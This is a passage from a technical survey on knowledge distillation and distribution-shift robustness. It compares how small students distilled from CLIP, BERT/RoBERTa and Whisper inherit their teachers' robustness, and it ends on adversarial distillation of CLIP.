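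The teacher's robustness also matters. With a weaker CLIP teacher, whose worst-group accuracy on CelebA-HQ was 75.68%, the worst-group accuracy of the student trained on real images fell from 53.44% to 38.36%. Popp and colleagues compared ConfiG with six other methods but not with DAD, so we can't tell from these results whether ConfiG or DAD makes better images for ImageNet. ConfiG needs far more computation per image than DAD's single gradient step, and its test sets are much smaller.

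### Corruptions, clean accuracy and attacks

DAD students also inherit their teacher's weaknesses. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that zero-shot CLIP models were more robust than standard ImageNet classifiers to natural shifts, but generally not to synthetic ones. DAD students show the same pattern, performing well on renditions and sketches but relatively poorly on the artificial noise and blur of ImageNet-C. DAT, which also trains on VQGAN images but has no CLIP teacher, cut the corruption error of the AugReg ViT-B/16 from 54.50 to 44.65, so the VQGAN images themselves are not the cause.

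Newer distillation methods may reduce the problem. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains a small CLIP model to reproduce relations between the teacher's image and text vectors. It reports lower corruption error than CLIP-KD, an earlier CLIP distillation method, and gains of 1.1 to 2.0 points on the natural ImageNet shifts. Both students learn from CLIP, so the comparison does not show whether either handles corruptions better than a network trained without CLIP.

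Gaining robustness to shifts can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. The ResNet-34's clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.6%. A network this small has little spare capacity, and it now has to fit altered images and full probability distributions as well as the labels. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is also only 75.5%, below the 79.91% of the AugReg ViT-B/16, so some of what the student copies is wrong.

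Zhou and colleagues also test the student against deliberate attacks and report a robust accuracy of 0.0% under AutoAttack. They don't state the budget ε, so the result doesn't show whether the student would resist a very small perturbation. A low score is unsurprising, despite the word "adversarial" in the method's name, because the VQGAN removes the fine pixel patterns that an attacker would use. The student therefore never trains on them, and the ordinary CLIP that supplies its targets has no resistance to them either.

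## Text embeddings as targets, and small CLIP models trained on web data

Discrete adversarial distillation trains a student to match CLIP's predictions on ImageNet images and altered versions of them. RISE, from 2023, still uses a fairly small set of labelled images but takes part of the student's target from CLIP's text encoder. TinyCLIP, also from 2023, trains a small CLIP model as the student on hundreds of millions of captioned web images.

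### RISE: a text vector as the target

*A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces RISE, a method for domain generalization, where a model trains on pictures from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is then tested on pictures from a domain left out of training. A picture of a dog also contains a background, lighting and perhaps brushstrokes, which a short text about a dog can leave out. RISE therefore pulls the student's vector for an image towards a text vector for the image's class.

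The obvious text would be "a photo of a dog", but its vector partly encodes that the picture is a photograph. RISE instead uses the 80 text templates recommended for CLIP, which also mention art and tattoos, and averages their vectors:

e(y) = (1/80) · Σ over templates t of ψ(t, y)

Here ψ(t, y) is the text encoder's vector for template t with the name of class y filled in. Roughly, each vector is the sum of a class part and a style part. All 80 vectors for a class share the same class part, so averaging preserves it. The style parts point in different directions but cancel only partly, because many templates contain the word "photo".

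Two losses use this average. The first, the absolute distance loss, rewards the student for bringing its image vector s(x) close to it:

L_abs = 1 − cos(s(x), e(y))

A linear layer on top of the student gives s(x) the same number of dimensions as CLIP's text vectors. The second, the relative distance loss, adds a landmark for each training domain d, namely the vector e(d, y) of a text such as "a cartoon of a dog":

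L_rel = Σ over d of [cos(s(x), e(d, y)) − cos(e(y), e(d, y))]²

Suppose the averaged dog vector has a cosine of 0.95 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.90 with "a cartoon of a dog", and the student's vector has cosines of 0.80 and 0.60. The loss is 0.15² + 0.30² ≈ 0.11, and most of the correction comes from the cartoon landmark. Both losses are zero when s(x) equals e(y), so adding the second does not change the goal. Huang and colleagues added it because training rarely reaches that point, and the landmarks give the student more information about where the point is. The full method adds both losses to cross-entropy with the true label and ordinary distillation from CLIP's soft labels.

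The students were ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and the teacher was a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines several photo collections, OfficeHome shows everyday objects in different styles, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photos of wildlife from different places. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on Terra Incognita was only 34.1%, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher on that dataset before distillation. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent on the held-out domains, averaged over three runs.

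| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP teacher | 96.1 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 50.2 | 77.7 |
| Student, labels only | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 69.5 |
| Student, with CLIP's soft labels | 88.4 | 80.7 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 72.5 |
| Student, with absolute loss as well | 89.0 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| Student, full RISE | 89.4 | 81.7 | 71.6 | 52.3 | 73.8 |

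RISE gains 4.3 points over training on labels alone, but ordinary soft labels account for 3.0 of them. The pattern is the same for ResNet-18, which rises from 65.4% to 68.6% with soft labels and to 69.6% with the full method.

Tests on PACS support the reasoning behind the averaged text vector, though the differences are small for a benchmark like this. Soft labels alone gave 88.4% accuracy, and adding the absolute loss with CLIP's image vectors in place of its text vectors left that unchanged. With text vectors, the student reached 88.5% using the single template "a photo of a …" and 89.0% using all 80 templates, so nearly all of the loss's benefit came from the averaging.

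The absolute loss works without soft labels, raising PACS accuracy from 85.7% to 87.8%. This result is more practical because CLIP only has to compute one vector per class and doesn't have to process any images.

In these experiments, the held-out domain is new to the student but largely familiar to CLIP. Some of the 80 templates also name styles outside the training domains. RISE can therefore show that CLIP helps a student with styles new to the student, but not that the student would do as well on a style unfamiliar to CLIP.

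### TinyCLIP: a smaller CLIP cut from a larger one

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *TinyCLIP*, shrink both of CLIP's encoders, so the student can still classify images by any list of texts. Their first technique, affinity mimicking, carries soft labels over to captions. For a batch of images with vectors I_i and captions with vectors T_j, the affinity of image i with caption j is

A(i, j) = exp(I_i · T_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(I_i · T_k / τ)

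Ordinary CLIP training compares an image's affinities with the captions in a batch to a target of one for its own caption and zero for every other. TinyCLIP uses the teacher's affinities as the target instead, so a picture of a spaniel may partly match a caption about another dog in the same batch. A second loss does the same from captions to images. In a test with one pass over the data, affinity mimicking reached 55.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 53.4% for CLIP's usual loss.

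The second technique, weight inheritance, starts the student as a cut-down copy of a trained CLIP. In the manual version, Wu and colleagues keep the first k channels of the image encoder and evenly spaced layers of the text encoder. In the automatic version, training also adjusts masks that switch off attention heads, neurons and channels until the model reaches the desired size. Large cuts happen in stages of 25%, with further distillation after each. For a student half the original size, ImageNet accuracy after one pass over the data was 37.8% without inherited weights, 54.0% with the manual method and 54.9% with the automatic one. At least in short training, the starting weights matter far more than the choice of loss.

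The main students came from a ViT-B/32 that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion image–text pairs. Distillation then used LAION-400M, a smaller set of such pairs. The table compares two students with the original CLIP and with an OpenCLIP model of the same size that trained on LAION-400M without a teacher. The students' names give the number of parameters in the image encoder. The 45M model has another 18 million in its text encoder, while CLIP ViT-B/32 has 88 million in its image encoder and 38 million in its text encoder. All figures are zero-shot accuracies in per cent.

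| Model | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | ObjectNet | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, no teacher | 62.9 | 55.1 | 21.7 | 73.4 | 28.9 | 49.4 |
| TinyCLIP, 63M | 63.9 | 55.7 | 22.8 | 74.1 | 31.2 | 50.8 |
| TinyCLIP, 45M | 61.4 | 52.6 | 19.8 | 71.5 | 29.1 | 48.8 |

The 45M student has half of CLIP's parameters but beats it by 2.1 points on ImageNet-R and 6.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. It is slightly worse on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds, and 11.8 points worse on ImageNet-A. Wu and colleagues take the two gains as evidence that their distilled models are robust. But the OpenCLIP model, which had no teacher, also beats CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch and does much worse on ImageNet-A. This pattern seems to come from LAION's images, and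 distillation isn't needed to explain it.

Newer small CLIP models are much more accurate. In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models meant for phones. They stored two CLIP teachers' embeddings of every training picture, its web caption and five machine-written captions, so the students could learn to reproduce the teachers' image–text affinities without the teachers having to run during training. The smallest model, with an image encoder of 11.4 million parameters, reaches 71.5% on ImageNet and averages 57.6% on ImageNet distribution shifts. In the same evaluation, a TinyCLIP with a 40-million-parameter image encoder scores 59.8% and 46.5%, and the original CLIP ViT-B/16, with 86 million, scores 68.3% and 55.9%. These results don't show how much of the students' robustness comes from their teachers, and neither does the 2026 comparison of two distilled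 students in *CLIP-RD*.

### Where CLIP's robustness to shifts comes from

Answering that question requires effective robustness, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for their distilled encoders. For a model f it is

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

where β is a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet alone. On ImageNet-V2, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points compared with the original test set, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

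Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of this difference: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, training with captions, testing with text prompts, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out size, since training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

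To test whether captions make CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures and this text, as CLIP does, and another on the pictures with ordinary class labels. On most shifts, both sets showed the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. The reverse experiment used about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, which do produce robust models under CLIP training. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shifts, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP trained on the same pictures with full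 captions. Trying over a hundred combinations of prompts and training on ImageNet with several contrastive losses also made little difference to robustness. This leaves the kind of training images as the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

In one test directly relevant to RISE, they froze OpenAI's trained text encoder and trained a new image encoder against it on the ImageNet images that have captions. Accuracy rose, but effective robustness did not. The text encoder's vectors alone were therefore not enough to transfer robustness, even though it had been trained on 400 million pairs. RISE differs in important ways, since it averages templates, adds soft labels and trains on several domains at once. But Huang and colleagues report only accuracy on the held-out domain, so part of RISE's gain may come from better classification in general.

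Training images affect robustness to some shifts more than others. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from CLIP's training data, its effective robustness on stylistic shifts such as sketches fell close to that of ImageNet models, but it barely changed on natural shifts. Effective robustness also depends on the reference. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) cites a later study that used the Flickr pictures as a second reference alongside ImageNet and found that none of its models, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. CLIP is robust relative to models trained on ImageNet. That comparison is relevant for a small ImageNet classifier, but less obviously so for a student that was also trained on web data.

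Crabbé and colleagues also looked for signs of robustness inside the models. In most of the robust CLIP encoders, a few components of the image vector are far larger than the rest, a pattern they found in none of the non-robust models they examined. Checking a student for such components could give a first hint of whether it has acquired its teacher's representation. Their absence would prove little, however, because fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet removes them, yet the fine-tuned models keep some of their effective robustness.

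### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data?

A small CLIP model trained on web data could get its robustness from its teacher or from the images themselves, as a CLIP model trained without a teacher would. Separating the two requires training the same student on the same images with and without a teacher and comparing effective robustness. The teacher's training data also matters. If the teacher was trained on no data beyond the student's, a gain must come from distillation itself. A teacher trained on broader data could also pass on what it learned from images that are not in the student's training set.

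TinyCLIP allows a rough version of this comparison because the OpenCLIP model in its table was trained on the same 400 million pairs. The 63M student is 1.0 point better than that model on ImageNet and 1.2 points better on average across the five shifts, while the 45M student is 1.5 and 1.3 points worse, respectively. Accuracy under shift changes by about as much as ImageNet accuracy, so there is no sign that the teacher added effective robustness. However, the comparison is confounded because the students are smaller and started with weights from a model trained on LAION-2B. Inherited weights may carry robustness by themselves, as the fine-tuned CLIP models suggest.

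*CLIP-KD* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2023) provides the cleanest control. It trained several small CLIP models on about 15 million captioned web pictures, once without a teacher and once with a teacher that had trained on the same pictures. Its method combines three losses: the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's vectors, an affinity-matching loss as in TinyCLIP, and CLIP's contrastive loss applied between the student's vectors and the teacher's. The squared distance worked best when each loss was used alone. The teacher, a ViT-B/16, scores 37.0% on ImageNet, 32.1% on V2, 48.4% on R and 26.0% on Sketch. Each cell below gives the student's accuracy in per cent without and then with this teacher.

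| Student's image encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 30.6 → 34.9 | 25.6 → 30.1 | 35.7 → 43.5 | 17.4 → 21.9 |
| MobileViT-S | 32.6 → 36.0 | 27.6 → 31.1 | 39.5 → 44.5 | 20.1 → 23.5 |
| Swin-T | 36.4 → 40.2 | 31.1 → 34.9 | 45.9 → 51.4 | 24.4 → 28.2 |
| MobileNetV3 | 25.1 → 27.0 | 20.7 → 23.0 | 29.2 → 30.6 | 13.4 → 14.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 32.6 → 35.4 | 27.8 → 30.6 | 40.9 → 44.7 | 20.7 → 23.7 |
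| ResNet-18 | 28.6 → 31.4 | 24.0 → 26.9 | 35.3 → 39.2 | 18.1 → 20.0 |

Every student improves on every test set, and Swin-T overtakes its teacher. Gains on ImageNet-R reach 7.8 points, but accuracy there also rises faster than on ImageNet among models trained without distillation. A straight line fitted to the teacher and the six undistilled students rises by about 1.5 points on ImageNet-R for every point on ImageNet. It predicts 44.0% for the distilled ViT-T/16, which scores 43.5%. With a separate line for each shifted test set, all six distilled students stay within about 1.2 points of the prediction, and on ImageNet-R they average half a point below it. Distillation therefore made these models more accurate, but no more robust than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. All of them are weak by current standards, and Yang and colleagues did not test ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

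The MobileCLIP2 results allow a similar check on much stronger models. Faghri and colleagues compare their ViT-B/16 student with a nearly identical model trained without a teacher on the same two billion pairs, a filtered web collection called DFN. The student's two teachers also learned from DFN. The student scores 3.2 points higher on ImageNet (79.4% against 76.2%) and 4.1 points higher on the shifts (66.4% against 62.3%). Among undistilled models trained on DFN, going from the ViT-B/16 to a larger model adds 1.25 points on the shifts for every point on ImageNet, so one would expect the student's better ImageNet accuracy alone to add 4.0 points on the shifts. Most other models in the MobileCLIP2 family lie about one point above the line through those two undistilled models, which may be a small benefit of distillation or an effect of their different architectures, larger input images and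 machine-written captions. The choice of web data has at least as large an effect, since an undistilled ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp, another filtered collection, lies about two points above the same line.

When teacher and student learn from the same data, the student's robustness appears to come almost entirely from that data. A teacher trained on more data than its student can add to that robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained students only on ImageNet to imitate CLIP's vectors, and the students still gained effective robustness, which could only have come from the teacher. The size of the gain depended on the kind of shift. Their largest student, a copy of CLIP's ResNet-50x16, came within 0.6 points of its teacher on ImageNet and 1.6 on ImageNet-V2, but fell short by 8.0 points on ObjectNet, 15.6 on sketches, 17.8 on ImageNet-A and 18.6 on renditions. The gaps on sketches and renditions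 are consistent with a lack of pictures in those styles in the student's training data. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs, so a lack of drawings can't explain the gap there.

Studies with ImageNet-sized data also disagree about how much the choice of teacher matters. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* found that the teacher's robustness was the most important factor. According to *ShiftKD* (2023), a benchmark of distillation under distribution shift, both the teacher's robustness and biases in the training data limit the student. But in one of its examples, a student whose teacher was trained to ignore differences between domains scored 64.91% on OfficeHome, hardly better than the 64.75% with an ordinary teacher. A teacher can make a large difference only if it is much more robust than the student would be without it. CLIP, for example,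 is much more robust than an ImageNet classifier.

The missing experiment for small CLIP models would test whether a teacher trained on more data makes the student more robust when the student's web data is held fixed. Yang and colleagues trained two ViT-T/16 students that could be used for this, both on the same 15 million images. The student whose ViT-B/16 teacher was pretrained on LAION-400M reached 42.6% on ImageNet, 7.7 points more than the student whose teacher was trained only on those 15 million images. They tested the stronger student on ImageNet and on matching images with captions, but reported no results on shifted images. Testing both students on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch would show whether the 7.7-point gain comes with effective robustness that the student's own data could not supply.

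## Language and speech models: do small students inherit robustness?

Text and speech have distribution shifts of their own. A model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles may later get questions about news reports, and a speech recognizer trained on formal Arabic may have to transcribe a dialect. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, asked how much of a teacher's robustness to such shifts a small language model inherits. They define robustness as plain accuracy on the shifted data:

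φ(θ) = E over (x, y) from P_shift of 1[f_θ(x) = y]

The bracket equals one when the model f with weights θ answers correctly and zero otherwise. A new distillation method succeeds if its student has a higher φ than one trained with standard distillation.

This definition does not measure whether a student inherits robustness from its teacher, which would also require the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy of the same student trained without a teacher. Kannangara and Dutta report neither. Unlike effective robustness, φ also rises when a model simply gets better at the task.

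### How much standard distillation passes on

Earlier studies of BERT and RoBERTa, two families of pretrained text models, do report these figures. They mostly use natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a common training set, covers many kinds of text, while SNLI is based on image captions. HANS tests whether a model relies on a shortcut often learned from such data, which is to treat sentences with the same words as implying each other. The shortcut fails on "The lawyer thanked the singer", which does not imply "The singer thanked the lawyer". A model that always follows the shortcut scores 50% on HANS, the same as guessing.

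*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compares BERT (109 million parameters) with its distilled version, DistilBERT (66 million), and with a model of DistilBERT's size pretrained without a teacher. *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) distils RoBERTa-large (355 million) into DistilRoBERTa (82 million), gradually scaling up the teacher's logits during training. Its baseline is DistilRoBERTa fine-tuned on labels alone, but DistilRoBERTa was already a distilled model before this fine-tuning. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023) uses a much smaller student, TinyBERT (4.4 million). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

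| Study | Test | Student without this teacher | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | MNLI (familiar) | 81.6 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Du and colleagues | HANS (shifted) | 52.2 | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| Li and colleagues | MNLI (familiar) | 83.8 | 84.5 | 90.2 |
| Li and colleagues | HANS (shifted) | 58.6 | 61.2 | 78.2 |
| Stacey and Rei | SNLI (familiar) | 78.3 | 80.3 | 90.6 |
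| Stacey and Rei | MNLI (shifted) | 54.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 |

In all three studies, the distilled student trails its teacher by much more on shifted text than on familiar text. The gap grows from 1.9 to 8.6 points for DistilBERT and roughly doubles or triples for the other two. But students trained without these teachers have about the same gaps, so distillation mostly fails to repair a weakness small models already have. Du and colleagues partly blame distillation itself, because their distilled models lost slightly more accuracy under shift, relative to BERT, than models of the same size made without it. That difference is small, and on HANS all the small models are so close to 50% that their accuracy could hardly fall further.

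Stacey and Rei got better results by having the teacher label generated text as well, as did Li and colleagues. Stacey and Rei asked GPT-3 for sentences from the kinds of text in MNLI, such as magazine articles, without showing it any examples. About 48,000 generated sentence pairs raised TinyBERT's MNLI accuracy from 55.8% to 57.2%, and accuracy also rose on kinds of text they had not requested. The teacher's soft labels were essential, since training on the labels GPT-3 had been told to aim for gave only 45.6%, well below the student that saw no generated text.

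Li and colleagues trained a generator to replace masked words so that student and teacher disagreed as much as possible, similar to ConfiG's approach for images. Combined with the gradual scaling, this brought the student to 87.2% on MNLI and 68.6% on HANS, about halfway from the baseline to the teacher on both. CLIP's students on ImageNet also closed about half of the gap on renditions and sketches. But the same method barely helped on PAWS, a set of question pairs with similar wording but often different meanings. The student reached 35.2% there, against 34.8% for the baseline and 43.3% for the teacher, although it had matched its teacher on ordinary question pairs.

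### Invariance-weighted distillation

Kannangara and Dutta also use generated text, but they don't trust the teacher equally on every example. A teacher may owe a correct answer to some surface feature, such as sentence length or an informal tone, and its soft label is then a poor target. Their method, invariance-weighted distillation (IWD), looks for such cases by rewriting the input. GPT-4.1-mini writes up to five variants of each training example, changing vocabulary, structure or style while keeping the correct answer. IWD then measures how much the teacher T disagrees with itself across the K versions of example i and turns the result into a weight:

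D_i = average over all pairs u < v of d(T(x_i^u), T(x_i^v))

w_i = exp(−D_i / τ)

For classification, d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For extracted answers and names, it is one minus the overlap between the two outputs. The temperature τ, usually 1, belongs to the weighting and is separate from the distillation temperature. After rescaling the weights to average one in each batch, the student minimises, summed over all versions,

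L = (1 − λ) · CE(S(x), y) + λ · w_i · KL(S(x), T(x))

so the true label counts for relatively more where the teacher is unstable.

The weighting only mildly reduces the influence of an inconsistent teacher. Suppose the teacher is certain of one answer for three of the six versions and certain of another for the other three. Nine of the 15 pairs then disagree completely, which gives D_i = 0.42 and a weight of 0.66. An example on which the teacher never changes its answer has a weight of 1, so a teacher that is wrong on half the versions keeps about two thirds of its influence.

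Kannangara and Dutta prove that the weighting reduces the part of the student's gradient due to variation in the teacher's predictions between versions, relative to the part due to the teacher's average prediction. The proof assumes this variation is random and averages to zero. If the teacher applies the same shortcut to every version, the shortcut becomes part of the average and gets full weight.

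They tested IWD on two student models. DeBERTa-v3-xsmall is a text encoder, and Qwen2.5-0.5B is a small generative model whose teacher has 1.5 billion parameters. The main text lists the DeBERTa teacher as the "base" model, but the appendix lists it as the "small" model. The table compares plain distillation, distillation on the rewritten examples with equal weights, and IWD. The first two tasks are inference, scored by accuracy, and question answering, scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. All figures are percentages.

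| Test | DeBERTa, plain | DeBERTa, equal weights | DeBERTa, IWD | Qwen, plain | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, IWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 82.02 | 85.31 | 84.66 | 81.88 | 82.48 | 83.21 |
| HANS | 52.34 | 60.95 | 61.45 | 51.69 | 52.79 | 54.95 |
| SNLI | 78.26 | 80.21 | 80.91 | 78.25 | 76.99 | 80.57 |
| SQuAD v2 (familiar) | 70.64 | 51.50 | 51.40 | 75.48 | 47.96 | 48.84 |
| NewsQA | 39.47 | 54.35 | 55.11 | 16.43 | 19.53 | 20.34 |
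| Natural Questions | 28.23 | 51.93 | 52.06 | 40.89 | 57.12 | 57.25 |

On the shifted inference tests, IWD gains an average of 4.3 points over plain distillation, 2.6 of them from the rewritten examples alone. On shifted question answering, it gains 14.9 points, 14.5 of them from the rewriting. On the other two tasks, recognizing names and judging sentiment, rewriting alone lowered average accuracy under shift, and adding the weighting raised it to slightly above plain distillation. For sentiment, Kannangara and Dutta switched to sharper weighting and another measure of disagreement because these gave better results, which favours IWD in that comparison.

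The large gains in question answering come with a loss of about 19 to 27 points on SQuAD v2, the familiar test. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that rewriting moved the training data away from the original distribution. More specifically, the rewritten examples may have taught the students to answer nearly every question. About half of the test questions in SQuAD v2 have no answer in the text, and a model must recognize this. Students that answered nearly everything would see their scores fall to around 50% on SQuAD v2 and rise on test sets where most questions have answers. Part of the gain would then come from answering more often rather than from robustness. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions could show whether this happened.

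With IWD, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 examples also raised DeBERTa's HANS accuracy from 52.0% to 68.2%, a larger gain than IWD's advantage over plain distillation in the table. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain with 50,000 examples, because there are no results for plain distillation at that size.

### Whisper distilled for Arabic

In one speech recognition study, a student beat its teacher on unfamiliar data. Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed (2024), in *To Distill or Not to Distill?*, distilled Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's multilingual speech recognizer, into smaller models for Arabic only. Whisper has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text, with 32 layers each. They made each student by removing layers from the encoder, the decoder or both, and keeping evenly spaced ones, so the student started with some of the teacher's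 weights, as in TinyCLIP.

The training text came from the teacher, a procedure called pseudo-labelling. Whisper transcribed recordings from several Arabic collections, and Waheed and colleagues discarded its transcript whenever the word error rate against the human one exceeded 80%. This removed 28% of the segments. With ŷ for the teacher's transcript, the loss is

L = CE(S(x), ŷ) + 0.8 · KL(S(x), T(x))

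The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% when a model invents text.

As a test on unfamiliar speech, native speakers transcribed 13 hours of television series in five dialects that none of the models had trained on. The table gives word error rates in per cent. "Familiar" is the average over four public test sets whose training portions were in the students' data.

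| Model | Parameters | Familiar | Algerian | Yemeni | Emirati | Palestinian | Jordanian | Five dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 (teacher) | 1.5 billion | 27.6 | 106.4 | 77.3 | 63.8 | 51.1 | 42.3 | 68.2 |
| Student, 8 + 8 layers, 100 hours | 0.44 billion | 41.8 | 91.4 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 73.2 | 66.2 | 78.3 |
| Student, 16 + 16 layers, 100 hours | 0.80 billion | 29.4 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 64.6 | 61.0 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
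| Student, 32 + 16 layers, 500 hours | 1.12 billion | 22.2 | 74.6 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 | 56.9 |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that their distilled models generalize well to unseen dialects. The averages support this, but the results for individual dialects are more mixed. The student with 16 + 16 layers is slightly better than its teacher on average only because it does much better on Algerian, where the teacher makes more errors than there are words. On Jordanian and Palestinian, which the teacher handles best, this student is 8 to 10 points worse than the teacher, compared with less than two points worse on familiar speech. The largest student beats the teacher by more than five points on familiar speech but only ties with it on these two dialects. So on unfamiliar dialects where the teacher works reasonably well, the students keep less of its ability than they do on familiar speech,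 as in the image and text studies.

The filter probably explains some of the improvement on the hardest dialects, because it removes the teacher's worst transcripts from the training data. For the student with 16 + 16 layers, training without the filter raised the average error on the five dialects from 66.3% to 71.2%, which is worse than the teacher's. For a student with 32 + 16 layers and 100 hours of speech, the error rose from 61.1% to 65.8%. The filter needs human transcripts, so these students did not learn from the teacher alone.

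The students also specialized in Arabic, while the teacher covered many languages. Specialization doesn't always help, since fine-tuning Whisper-large-v2 itself on two Arabic datasets raised its error on the five dialects from 68.2% to 93.2%, but the students trained on a broader mix. Fine-tuning the teacher on the same mix, and training the cut-down networks on the human transcripts, would show how much distillation contributed. Without these controls, the students' lead over their teacher can't be compared with the results for image students, which mostly trained on less varied data than their teachers.

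### Word-substitution attacks on BERT students

Deliberate attacks on text usually replace words. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, finds the words that matter most to a model's prediction and swaps them for close synonyms. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RoSearch*, used it to attack two students distilled from BERT that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The students' accuracy fell from 89.0% and 90.7% to 7.1% and 6.2%. BERT's fell from 92.3% to 12.4%, so the teacher had little robustness to pass on.

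Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on adversarial examples, which raised its accuracy under attack to 21.3%. A student of this more robust teacher reached only 7.3%, against 7.1% with the ordinary teacher. Adding the teacher's adversarial examples to the training data raised the student's accuracy under attack to 7.9%. ARD and RSLAD students, by contrast, get much of their robustness from training on new perturbations generated against the student itself. The failure in text may therefore be due more to the training procedure than to language. With images too, Lee and Chung (2026) found in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that a more robust teacher often fails to improve the student or even harms it. They trace this to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. The student memorizes noise if the teacher is confident about these images, and is harmed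 less if the teacher is uncertain.

Guo and colleagues improved robustness much more by changing the student's architecture. Their search method, RoSearch, distils BERT into many small networks and selects for accuracy, small size and resistance to TextFooler. The best network had 45.8% accuracy under attack and 84.1% on unaltered reviews. It was far more robust than its teacher, so it can't have inherited that robustness. Because the search selected for resistance to TextFooler, the result doesn't show how well these networks would resist a different attack.

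Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) later examined four word-substitution methods in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, and found that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning of the text. When the meaning changes, a model may be right to change its answer, so accuracies of 6% or 7% exaggerate its weakness. Image attacks rarely have this problem because their pixel changes are kept small.

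Li and colleagues got very different numbers with another test. They ran TextFooler on every model in the comparison, let it replace at most 15% of the words, filtered the results for quality and tested all models on the pooled examples. On the same film reviews, BERT scored 84.4%, DistilBERT 82.3% and their best student 84.5%. Most of the pooled examples were aimed at other models, so they were much easier to resist. Guo and colleagues also saw this effect, with their two students still correctly classifying 53.7% and 56.4% of the examples aimed at BERT. The pooled test shows that students can handle altered text about as well as their teachers, but it does not replace attacking each model directly, as AutoAttack does with images.

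## Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP distilled into small CLIP models: multi-objective adversarial distillation

TinyCLIP, MobileCLIP2 and the CLIP-KD students learned from ordinary CLIP teachers, which have no adversarial robustness to pass on. *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience* (Dong, Liu et al., 2025) first fine-tuned its teacher, a CLIP ViT-L/14, adversarially with TeCoA, then distilled it into three smaller CLIP models, ViT-B/32, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The students trained on ImageNet but were also meant to resist attacks on 14 datasets they had not trained on, an ability called zero-shot adversarial robustness.

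Ordinary adversarial distillation fell short of this second goal. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 2/255, a distilled ViT-B/32 reached 29.13% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 27.03% for the same network trained with TeCoA and no teacher. But across SUN397, Flower102, and CIFAR-100, the distilled model averaged 16.87%, while the TeCoA model averaged 19.36%. Dong and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the kind of adversarial examples used in distillation.

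### Untargeted and targeted adversarial examples

An untargeted attack, such as standard PGD, lowers the probability of the correct class y and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack chooses a wrong class t beforehand and raises its probability. It takes the same kind of steps as PGD, but down the gradient of the loss for t instead of up the gradient of the loss for y:

x̂ ← Proj( x̂ − η · sign(∇ CE(S(x̂), t)) )

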